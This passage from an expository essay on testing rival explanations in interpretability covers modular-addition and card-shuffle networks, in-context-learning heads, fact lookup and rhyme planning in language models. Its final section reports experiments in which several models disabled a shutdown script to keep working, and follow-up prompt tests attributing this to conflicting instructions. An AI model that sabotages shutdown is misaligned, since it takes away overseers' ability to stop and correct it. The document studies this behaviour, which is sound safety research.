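The extra factor doesn't depend on c, so both algorithms rank the answers in the same order. But it makes Pizza's scores depend on how far apart the two inputs are. On a clock with k = 1, the sums 12 + 1, 11 + 2 and 10 + 3 all come to 1. Clock gives that answer a score of 1 each time, while Pizza gives it 0.97, 0.71 and 0.26. Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoints for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the centre, so they can't be used to distinguish an answer of 8 from an answer of 10.

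Zhong and colleagues used p = 59, which is odd, so no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some are close. Their networks avoided this problem by using several circles with different frequencies, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not on another. A constant-attention network had an accuracy of 32.8% when they kept only one circle and above 90% when they kept three.

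### Measures that separate the two

Zhong and colleagues defined two measures to distinguish the algorithms. One of them, gradient symmetricity, is the average cosine similarity between the effect on a logit of slightly moving the point for a and the effect of slightly moving the point for b. It is 1 if the two effects always point in the same direction. In Pizza the effects are the same because only the sum of the two points matters, whereas in Clock the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is.

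Distance irrelevance looks at the logit of the right answer:

distance irrelevance = average spread among pairs with the same a − b ÷ spread among all pairs

where spread means standard deviation. A low value means that the difference between the inputs largely determines the logit, as Pizza predicts.

| | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
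| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

Zhong and colleagues use symmetric gradients to rule out Clock, and treat low distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of Pizza. High distance irrelevance is weaker evidence for Clock, because a perfect Clock would give the right answer the same logit for every pair, leaving no variation to divide up. The 0.85 therefore describes how the network departs from the formula.

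They also isolated one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and found that the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its logits, and the Clock formula about 75%. A researcher who had only the Clock formula might have taken 75% as support for it and attributed the rest to noise. The two formulas have a correlation of about 0.90 over all inputs and answers, so a good fit to one is weak evidence against the other unless the researcher compares how well both fit.

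Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention to find out what makes a network learn one algorithm rather than the other. An attention rate of 0 meant constant attention, 1 meant standard attention, and values in between meant a weighted average. Low rates tended to produce Pizza and high rates Clock, with a fairly sharp change between them. The change came at a higher rate in wider networks. They attribute this to Pizza becoming relatively easier, because widening a network strengthens its MLP more than its attention. Some networks near the boundary may be hybrids that use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others.

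Neither algorithm explains most of the networks, however. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add. A list of rival mechanisms for this task should therefore have included "none of these" and given it a high probability.

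### Are Clock and Pizza the same algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two algorithms are versions of one, which they based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem. According to the theorem, a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the remainders are 3 and 10, for example, the number must be 10. Someone could therefore add modulo 91, which means keeping only the sum's remainder after division by 91, by finding the sum's remainders for 7 and 13 separately. Each remainder rules out most of the possible answers, and only one answer fits both.

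This works only if p splits into suitable factors, and 59 is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use a looser method that works whether or not p has such factors. A neuron that follows a wave of one frequency is active for a regularly spaced group of answers and inactive for the rest. A few waves of different frequencies overlap strongly only at the right answer.

They tested this on transformers and plain MLPs with one to four layers. Waves of this kind fitted the first-layer neurons closely, and many networks stayed fully accurate when the researchers replaced the neurons with the fitted waves. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of p, as their theory predicts.

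McCracken and colleagues originally expected networks to use the exact theorem. Some early results supported this, since networks favoured frequencies that divide p. But networks often learned only one such frequency alongside others that did not divide p, and the neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved alike. The researchers broadened the hypothesis to fit these results. It now covers more networks but rules out less, and it doesn't distinguish between Clock and Pizza. They compare it to a general search procedure that programmers can implement in different ways, and say that very different Clock and Pizza circuits can compute the same features.

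Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that Clock does not arise naturally in these networks. They took all the first-layer neurons that share a frequency and treated each pair of inputs as a point, with the neurons' values before the ReLU as its coordinates. The points should form a circle under Clock, where the network has already added the angles, and fill a disc under Pizza, where it has only averaged two points on a circle. The researchers tested a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both gave a disc, and two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation.

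They also proved why a circle should not appear. Suppose that every neuron receives one wave in a and one in b:

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

The points form a disc if φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, and a torus (the surface of a doughnut) if they vary independently. Networks that received the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, produced a torus. Across hundreds of trained networks, φ and ψ were nearly equal under both constant and standard attention.

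Some of the evidence still favours a difference between networks with constant and standard attention. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated the two older measures, gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance, on their own networks, the scores for the two groups overlapped, so neither measure could classify every network. But gradient symmetricity still separated the groups strongly. The distance between their distributions was 0.77 for gradient symmetricity and 0.21 for distance irrelevance, where 0 means identical distributions. A few neurons in the standard-attention networks also responded directly to a + b, which requires the kind of multiplication that Clock uses.

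When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, they found another result that the disc does not explain. The constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b, while the standard-attention network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. Both kinds of network seem likely to begin by adding the two points, with standard attention contributing some multiplication as well. If so, the Clock is better described as one end of a range than as a separate mechanism.

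### A small group

The other dispute was about groups. A group is a set of actions where doing one and then another always has the same effect as a single action in the set. One of the actions does nothing, and every action can be undone by an action in the set. For example, moving a clock hand forwards by a whole number of hours gives a group of 12 actions, and combining two of them is modular addition.

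The six ways of shuffling three cards also form a group. Each shuffle's name in the table is the order it turns ABC into, so BCA moves the first card to the end.

| Shuffle | Swaps needed | What it does to a triangle | Trace | Where C ends up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | Even | Nothing | 2 | Third |
| BCA | Even | Rotates it by a third of a turn | −1 | Second |
| CAB | Even | Rotates it the other way | −1 | First |
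| BAC | Odd | Reflects it | 0 | Third |
| ACB | Odd | Reflects it | 0 | Second |
| CBA | Odd | Reflects it | 0 | First |

The order of the shuffles matters. BCA followed by CBA, which reverses the cards, gives ACB. The same two shuffles in the opposite order give BAC.

There are two useful ways to break this group down. One is by subgroups, the smaller groups inside it. ABC and BAC form a subgroup because both leave C in third place, and so does any combination of them. Sorting all six shuffles by where C ends up gives three pairs, and sorting them by which card ends up third gives a different set of three pairs. The pairs in both sets are called cosets of the subgroup.

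The other way uses representations. A representation assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one shuffle after the other. If the three cards sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every shuffle is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, and a two-by-two matrix can describe it. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and is largest for the shuffle that leaves every card in place. A simpler representation, the sign, is 1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number.

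### Matrices or cosets?

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to combine two of the 120 possible shuffles of five cards. They proposed that the networks turn both shuffles into matrices and multiply them, then score each possible answer by multiplying the result by the matrix that undoes that answer and taking the trace. With three cards, the right answer would score 2 and every wrong answer 0 or −1. Clock is a special case in which the matrices rotate a clock hand and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)).

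They gave four kinds of evidence, mostly from one network that they studied closely:

- **Logits.** The traces from two representations, the sign and a four-dimensional relative of the triangle called the standard representation, explained 84.8% of the variation in the logits.
- **Embeddings.** Almost all the information in the input embeddings lay in the 17 dimensions that these two representations span, out of a possible 120.
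- **Hidden layer.** Chughtai and colleagues could recover the matrix for the combined shuffle from the activations.
- **Ablation.** Removing the directions that carry the standard matrix for the combined shuffle raised the network's loss from 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Removing directions that the algorithm does not use did no harm.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that many neurons took only a few distinct values before the ReLU, each corresponding to a coset. The algorithm they proposed can be explained with card shuffles. To check whether card C ends up first, the network compares the place where the first shuffle sends C with the place from which the second shuffle takes the first card. If the two places match, C ends up first.

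A neuron can do this by subtraction. In the earlier example of BCA followed by CBA, BCA sends C to second place, and CBA fills first place from third. The difference is 2 − 3 = −1, so C does not end up first. CBA fills second place from second place, and 2 − 2 = 0, so C does end up second. Since ReLU turns negative differences into zero, the network needs another neuron that subtracts in the opposite order. If either neuron is active, C is not in the place being checked. With five cards and five places, 25 such checks together determine the answer.

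Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five-card shuffles. In 126 of them, removing every neuron that did not respond selectively to cosets left accuracy unchanged. They also found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, except for the sign representation, where the matrices are single numbers.

Most of the evidence for the matrix algorithm fits the coset algorithm just as well. Suppose a network scores each answer by how many cards that answer puts in the right place. With three cards, the right answer scores 3 and a wrong one scores 1 or 0. Subtracting one from each score gives 2, 0 and −1, which are the traces in the table. The standard representation for five cards follows the same rule, so the logits cannot show whether a network multiplied matrices or counted cards.

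Stander and colleagues prove that values that depend only on a coset are combinations of a few representations. If the embeddings held such values, those representations would appear in them even if the network never used them as matrices. The ablations can't show whether it did, because they remove the coset information along with the matrices. Recovering the combined matrix from the hidden layer shows that the combined shuffle is present there in some form, but this must be true of any network that solves the task.

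### A control that the coset evidence failed

Stander and colleagues tested their own explanation more carefully than most, altering the networks in several ways and checking whether accuracy changed as the coset algorithm predicts. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, later made the same alterations to networks trained on addition modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, that group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only zero, so those networks cannot use the coset algorithm.

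| Alteration | Accuracy on five-card shuffles | Accuracy on addition with a limit of 53 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Add noise that averages 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that averages −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

The results go in the same direction in both columns. Networks without cosets also pass these tests, so passing them is weak evidence for cosets.

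Stander and colleagues had particularly emphasized another alteration, replacing ReLU with an absolute value. This made the networks' loss even lower, which they argued the matrix algorithm does not predict. But the networks for modular addition improved as well. Wu and colleagues explain why with the identity ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 parts cancel out across the network, so only the absolute values contribute, and using |x| alone doubles the useful signal.

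This control excludes only exact cosets, the kind Stander and colleagues had proposed. With a limit of 53, a network could still use the looser kind that McCracken and colleagues later described.

### What the two accounts had missed

Wu and colleagues found further structure in the same kind of network. In the three-card example, the matrices rotate and reflect the triangle, always moving corners onto corners. Wu and colleagues call a set of points that the matrices rearrange in this way a ρ-set, after the usual symbol for a representation. For the standard representation of the five-card group, the smallest such set has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

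Each neuron compares two of these points. It takes the place where the first shuffle sends one point and the place the second shuffle brings the other from, measures both along a fixed direction, and subtracts. The difference is zero if the two places coincide. Stander and colleagues described the same subtraction, but here the numbers come from the matrices in a representation rather than from arbitrary labels for places. The full circuit needs a neuron for every pair of points, or 25 for a set of five.

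Both earlier observations follow from this form. The neurons' values are built from a representation because the representation's matrices move the points, and they are constant on cosets because several shuffles send a given point to the same place. Wu and colleagues also prove the converse, that any neuron input with both properties must have this form.

The new account also explains a result that it was not designed to explain. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn the standard representation much more often than another four-dimensional representation. If networks multiplied whole matrices, the two should be about equally difficult to learn. But the smallest ρ-set for the other representation has ten points, so a complete circuit needs 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard representation.

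### Provable accuracy as a test

To test their account, Wu and colleagues used a method from Jason Gross and colleagues: if researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. For five-card shuffles, trying every input means running 14,400 pairs. The faster proof works as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the proposed explanation exactly.
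2. Calculate the margin by which it scores the right answer above every wrong one. Under the ρ-set account this margin is the same for all pairs, so a single run is enough.
3. Work out the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than that difference. The real network must get those pairs right.

If the idealised margin is 10 and the scores can shift by at most 6 in favour of a wrong answer, the network is certain to be correct. If they could shift by 12, it might still be correct, but the proof does not show it. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, because a wrong explanation makes the possible shift large and the guaranteed accuracy low.

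The method also deals with a weakness of causal scrubbing, which gives a perfect score to the hypothesis that everything matters. The equivalent here is running every input, which also gives a perfect guarantee but saves no time. The researchers report time as well as accuracy.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on five-card shuffles. Running every input took an average of 2.20 seconds per network and showed that the networks were essentially always right. The proof based on ρ-sets took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%. The guarantee was at least 95% for 45 of the networks and zero for roughly half. A proof based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network.

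When Wu and colleagues inspected the failures, many of the networks did not match their description. In some, the direction along which neurons measure the points varied from neuron to neuron. In others, some pairs of points had no neuron. Excluding all networks with either defect raised the average guarantee to 91.7% for the remaining 55. The average over all the networks is the fairer measure of how much the account explains, since the researchers made the exclusions after looking into poor results. But the failures did help them identify which networks they did not understand.

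The coset account's zero does not refute it. A researcher has to turn an informal explanation into an idealised network, and a clumsy translation can ruin the guarantee. The coset account specifies which shuffles should share a value but not what the values should be, so the proof had to allow for the worst possible values. Wu and colleagues accept that a poor guarantee is weak evidence against an explanation, while a tight one is strong evidence for it. They think the reverse is true of the alterations that Stander and colleagues made, where failing the test would be strong evidence against an explanation but passing it is only weak evidence in favour.

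### Exclusion or combination?

The dispute about shuffles ended closer to Chamberlin's combination of hypotheses than to Platt's exclusion of them. Stander and colleagues treated the matrix and coset accounts as competitors and rejected the matrix algorithm, but representations turned out to be part of the mechanism. Only the narrower claim that the hidden layer multiplies whole matrices lost support. The two accounts described different properties of the same neurons, so there was no need to work out how much each contributed, as there was with the causes of the Great Lakes basins.

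Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, cite this dispute as a reason for the field to adopt common standards. They describe the original accounts as partly correct but impossible to compare because of their methods. It seems doubtful that the methods prevented comparison, since Stander and colleagues had copied the earlier setup, and Wu and colleagues compared the accounts by working out what each implied about a neuron. The larger problem was that both accounts were incomplete.

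Listing rival hypotheses would probably have saved work here. If Chughtai and colleagues had listed "counts the cards in the right place" as an alternative, they could have seen before running anything that the logits would not separate it from their own hypothesis. A simple experiment would have been to count how many different values a neuron takes across the 120 shuffles. A neuron that checks where one card goes needs only five values, while one that computes an arbitrary combination of matrix entries could take up to 120. Stander and colleagues found the coset pattern by looking at a histogram of such values.

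The results for modular addition are more mixed. Platt's exclusion describes the work on constant-attention networks, where symmetric gradients ruled out Clock and the Pizza formula then fitted closely. For networks with standard attention, researchers now dispute whether the algorithms differ, rather than which one the networks use. The answer depends partly on when two descriptions count as the same explanation.

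Listing rival algorithms would have helped less in this case. Once researchers knew that a network places numbers on a circle, multiplying the points and adding them were natural alternatives, and checking whether the network's confidence depends on a − b requires only its outputs. With that check, researchers could have learned in early 2023 not to assume that similar networks all use Clock. But Nanda and colleagues might still have reached the same conclusion about their own network, which had standard attention. The list would also have left out whatever the networks without circles were doing.

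The wording of the list of hypotheses would also have mattered in the shuffle case. A researcher who listed "matrices" and "cosets" as separate hypotheses, and assumed that only one could be right, would have rejected matrices after seeing the histogram.

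## Rival mechanisms in language models

Researchers ran the card-shuffling networks on every possible input, but nobody can do that with a language model, and few of its tasks have a known list of candidate algorithms. Still, researchers have tested specific rival explanations against each other in several disputes. Two of the four disputes below concern parts of the network, one concerns whether a model plans ahead, and one concerns a model's apparent motives.

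### Copying or summarising

Language models can learn many kinds of task in context, not just regression. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", a model will probably continue with "small". Researchers have credited this ability to two kinds of attention head.

Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. The circuit for the Mary and John sentences contains four of them. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that such heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, in large models as well as small ones. The claim has to cover more than literal copying, because "big" does not occur earlier in the example, so there is no following token to copy.

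Function-vector heads carry a summary of the task, such as "give the opposite". If a researcher averages their outputs over many prompts for a task and adds the result to a run without useful examples, the model often performs the task. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) found that these heads attend mostly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads might, but that several did not behave like induction heads on sequences of random repeated tokens.

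Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They gave every head two scores:

- The induction score uses 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. It measures how much attention the head pays, from each token in the second half, to the token that came next the first time.
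- The function-vector score uses prompts whose example answers the researchers have shuffled. It measures how much the probability of the right answer rises when they replace the head's output with its average output for the task.

Shuffling keeps the prompt's words but breaks the link between each question and its answer. If the probability rises, the head's average output must carry information about the task that the shuffled examples no longer show.

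The two explanations predict different results from ablation. If induction heads drive the learning, removing the heads with the highest induction scores should lower accuracy the most, and if function-vector heads drive it, removing those should. Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt.

Removing function-vector heads did more damage than removing induction heads, especially in larger models. But removing induction heads also did more damage than removing random heads, and the two effects converged as the researchers removed more heads. These results suggest a mixture of two mechanisms.

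### Heads that do both

A head's induction score and its function-vector score are correlated. Yin and Steinhardt counted the top 2% of heads on each score as induction heads and function-vector heads, respectively. In seven of the 12 models no head made both lists, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. Yet in most models the function-vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Pythia 6.9B, one of the models, has 1,024 heads, so removing the top 10% by induction score takes out about 100 of them, probably including many of its function-vector heads. An ablation meant to test one explanation would therefore also remove many of the heads that the other explanation relies on.

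Yin and Steinhardt repeated the ablations, sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. Most of the damage in the earlier induction ablations had therefore come from removing heads that act as both induction and function-vector heads.

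This is good evidence that heads specialising in induction do not drive few-shot accuracy in the larger models, but weaker evidence that a summary of the task does. The function-vector score already measures how much a head helps with few-shot prompts, whereas the induction score measures where a head attends in random text. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for scoring and testing, but heads selected because they help with 26 few-shot tasks will probably help with others, whatever information they carry.

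The result also depends on the model's size and on what "in-context learning" means. In the smallest model, both kinds of head mattered about equally. The 2022 paper had measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, rather than accuracy on examples. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed with scale. The two sides had therefore partly been defending different claims.

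### What training histories add

The developers of the Pythia models saved copies at many stages of training, so Yin and Steinhardt could see when each kind of head appeared. Induction heads emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy started to rise with the induction heads and kept rising throughout training. Something other than strong function-vector heads must have produced the early gains. Induction heads are an obvious candidate, and ablations of fully trained models cannot rule them out.

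Many function-vector heads also began as induction heads. Their induction scores rose early, then declined as their function-vector scores grew. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the opposite direction, and they offer two explanations. Induction heads may be an early version of function-vector heads, which replace them because they work better. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with something else, in which case their induction scores fall only because their attention becomes more varied.

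Neither explanation fits all the evidence. Some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training, which the early-version account does not explain. Removing function-vector heads that do little induction also does a lot of damage, which is surprising if the combination is what matters.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training to see how this affects the development of function-vector heads. That would show whether function-vector heads need induction to develop, but it might not separate the two explanations, since fewer function-vector heads could fit both. It may be more useful to check whether the former induction heads still copy earlier matches on some kinds of text. They should if they combine the two mechanisms, but not if they have given up induction.

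### Three ways to look up a fact

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that models look up facts, such as Tim's favourite food, using a mixture of position, name (the lexical mechanism) and a direct pointer (the reflexive mechanism).

The design of transformers gives a reason to suspect a reflexive mechanism. Attention passes information only from earlier words to later ones, so in "Tim loves tea" the word "tea" can receive information about Tim, but "Tim" cannot receive information about tea. A model can therefore answer "What does Tim love?" lexically, by looking for the food that carries Tim's name, but it cannot answer "Who loves tea?" in the same way. For that question, an earlier step has to find the right person and store a pointer to that person.

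The importance of each mechanism should therefore depend on where the answer comes in its clause. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this with lists of 20 clauses, each containing three items. Their combined model gives clause i a score:

score of clause i = positional weight × bell curve centred on the patched position, + lexical weight if clause i contains the patched name, + reflexive weight if clause i contains the patched answer

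The scores determine the probability of each answer. The table gives the full results of removing one mechanism at a time for Gemma 2 2B. A value of 1 means a perfect match with the network's probabilities.

| Mechanism removed | Answer comes first in its clause | Answer comes second | Answer comes third |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
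| Reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| All three (every clause equally likely) | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

When the answer comes first, the lexical mechanism contributes almost nothing, as expected if attention cannot reach later tokens, and the reflexive mechanism takes its place. This pattern is stronger support than the close overall fit because it could be predicted from the design of transformers, whereas a model with enough adjustable weights can fit many patterns.

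The evidence supported a revised version of the positional mechanism. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched in a position from the middle of the list, many answers came from clauses close to that position, as though the positional signal were blurred. On the older view, that models use position alone, the signal picks out exactly one clause. Replacing the bell curve in the combined model with a single clause lowered the match from about 0.95 to about 0.85.

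The three mechanisms interact, so the table can't be turned into a fixed share for each. When the lexical and positional signals point to clauses near each other, the lexical signal gets stronger and the positional one weaker. When the lexical and reflexive signals do so, the reflexive signal suppresses the lexical one.

The mixture can also change as the text gets longer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the clauses, up to a total of about 10,000 tokens. Moderate amounts made little difference, but with more filler the lexical mechanism weakened and the model relied more on the positional mechanism, which became increasingly imprecise. They suggest this could explain why language models often miss information in the middle of long documents.

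### Planning a rhyme or improvising it

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have improvised, writing one word after another and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line, or it might have planned, choosing "rabbit" before it began the line and writing towards it. The researchers initially expected it to improvise.

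If the model plans the next line, changing the word it has chosen at the line break should change both the end of that line and the words leading up to it. If it improvises, there is no chosen word at the line break to change.

The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs using units, called features, that ideally each respond to one concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the newline token, before the second line began. The researchers suppressed both and added a feature for "green", trying one position in the prompt at a time. This changed the last word of the second line only when they did it at the newline.

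Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the middle of the line. The model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", without the comparison that had led up to "rabbit". When the researchers injected a word in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems. In those poems, the results are strong evidence against pure improvisation. In the rest, the transcoder may have failed to capture a plan, or the model may have improvised.

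Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment exactly because the model and the transcoder are proprietary, so they have turned to open models, with mixed results. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Suppressing the "habit" features did not change the words before the rhyme, so improvisation was the better explanation for that line.

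### Fixing the rhyme and writing towards it

A model could also settle on a rhyme early without writing towards it. To allow for this, *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides planning into two parts. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to output a particular word or concept later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write a context that suits it. For example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", which may cause it to output "Austin" two words later. But it would write "is" first whatever the capital was, so this is only forward planning.

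Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" because "accountant" follows it. The largest model chose "an" on more than 80% of the prompts that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Strengthening the features for the planned noun made "an" more likely, and removing them made it less likely. The largest model therefore plans both forward and backward, at least one word ahead.

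With couplets, however, Hanna and Ameisen found evidence of forward planning. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for the original rhyme sound and strengthened those for another sound. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with its normal rhyming rate of about 60%.

To look for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the original second line and from the second line written under steering, then had the steered model complete both. If the model had written the steered line to lead to the new rhyme, it should have been better at finding that rhyme for the steered line than for the original. It did about equally well on both.

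In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) were more positive. They studied 23 models, the smallest with a billion parameters, and call implicit planning a universal mechanism. They took the average difference in activations between lines with one rhyme and lines with another, and added it to the activations at the end of the first line. Nearly all the models then produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhyme.

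This result does not distinguish planning from improvisation. In most of the models, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line, which the second line has to rhyme with. An improvising model would still use that word to choose a rhyme when it reached the end of the second line, so changing its activations would change the rhyme whether or not the model had planned ahead.

Maar and colleagues have better evidence from another test. They took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the models supply a new final word. One such line was "And stood for years, enduring every trick", from a couplet about a brick house. Without the first line, the models still chose words from the original rhyme family more often than chance. After steering, they chose words from the new family at a similar rate. The subject of the first line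 cannot easily explain this, because steering changed the rhyme but not the first line.

The two tests of backward planning seem to conflict, but Hanna and Ameisen kept steering while the model completed each line, so the new rhyme was available whichever line the model was given. In the test by Maar and colleagues, the second line alone had to indicate the rhyme, so their test is probably more sensitive.

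Neither test shows how early the planning begins. A model that wrote most of the line without planning and then chose "golden" to prepare for "light" would still do well on the test by Maar and colleagues. Consistent with this, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma2 9B that carry information about the rhyme into the second line, and these affected the output mostly near the end of that line. Hanna and Ameisen also found features in their larger models that seemed to prepare short phrases such as "in the night". Many open models may therefore plan the last few words of a line rather than the whole line.

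### What happens at the line break

Anthropic's researchers had located the planned word at the newline. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked there in 14 open models from three families. In each family, linear probes decoded the coming rhyme from the newline activations more easily in the largest model than in the smallest. To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui took pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in words such as "fright" and "fear", patched activations from one into the other, and counted how often the rhyme changed. The table shows the results of patching every layer in four of the larger models.

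| Model | Patch at the last word of the first line | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In the ten models not shown, patching the newline changed the rhyme at most 7% of the time, so only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information the probes detected. In that model, five attention heads that move information from the last word to the newline accounted for about 90% of the effect. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma-3-27B and the others is much too large to be due to chance. Maar and colleagues also found strong newline steering in this model and in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test.

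These results show where the information is but not how the model uses it. Gemma-3-27B might copy "rhyme with fear" to the newline and use it only when predicting the last word, which would still be improvisation. A model could also plan without using the newline, by choosing its rhyme halfway through the second line and writing towards it. Patching the newline therefore tests Anthropic's account of where planning happens more directly than it tests whether the model plans.

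In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) applied an intervention like Anthropic's to four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. On Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin injected "around" at the newline and let the model write the whole line. Of 720 lines, 703 began with the injected word, but the rhyme hardly changed. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", kept the original rhyme.

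A simple count would have been misleading. With the injection, 38 of the 720 lines ended in the new rhyme group, compared with 21 without it, but some of the 38 ended in the injected word itself, "around". Excluding lines that ended in "around" reduced the counts to 23 and 17, a difference that could easily be chance.

Jacopin also ran a test that does not depend on finding the right features. In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin replaced all the activations at the newline with those from a poem that was identical except for the last word of the preceding line. The model switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. The test was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%, so the newline has little or no influence on the rhyme in this model.

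Jacopin presents these results as a limit on where Anthropic's finding applies, which seems right. They are strong evidence against a plan at the newline in Gemma 2 2B but little evidence about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is much larger. Planning also increased with model size in Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, so small models are a poor guide to what the best current models do.

### A model that resisted shutdown

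In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that several language models had sabotaged an attempt to shut them down. The models were solving arithmetic problems on a test computer and ran a command to get each new problem. After a few problems, they received a warning that the next request would shut the computer down. Some models disabled the shutdown script and kept working.

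A model might resist shutdown because it values its own survival. Or it might be unsure which instruction to follow, because it has been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. Google DeepMind's interpretability team investigated without examining any activations. The team read what Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote as it reasoned, formed a hypothesis about conflicting instructions, and tested it by changing the prompt.

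If the model valued survival more than obedience, clearer instructions should not stop it from resisting, and a worse threat should make it resist more. If the instructions had confused it, clarifying which instructions take priority should stop the resistance. The team ran each version 1,000 times.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Allowed the shutdown at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (no advance warning of a shutdown) | 7% |
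| A shutdown may come, and the model must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown has priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Solve the problems, with the shutdown coming only afterwards | 100% |

The team counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as a failure, even a look at the files, so the 7% does not mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of runs. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of the last three versions.

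The two explanations implied different behaviour, so changing the prompt was enough to tell them apart. The team could therefore also test OpenAI's models, whose activations outsiders cannot inspect.

### Replications and objections

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a small replication by a participant in one of its projects. In it, o4-mini interfered with the shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs with Palisade's prompt, and in none of 100 runs with prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's. Zero out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, so this result is weaker than the original. But the replication used Palisade's measure, which counts only actual interference, so the drop in interference does not depend on Google DeepMind's stricter definition.

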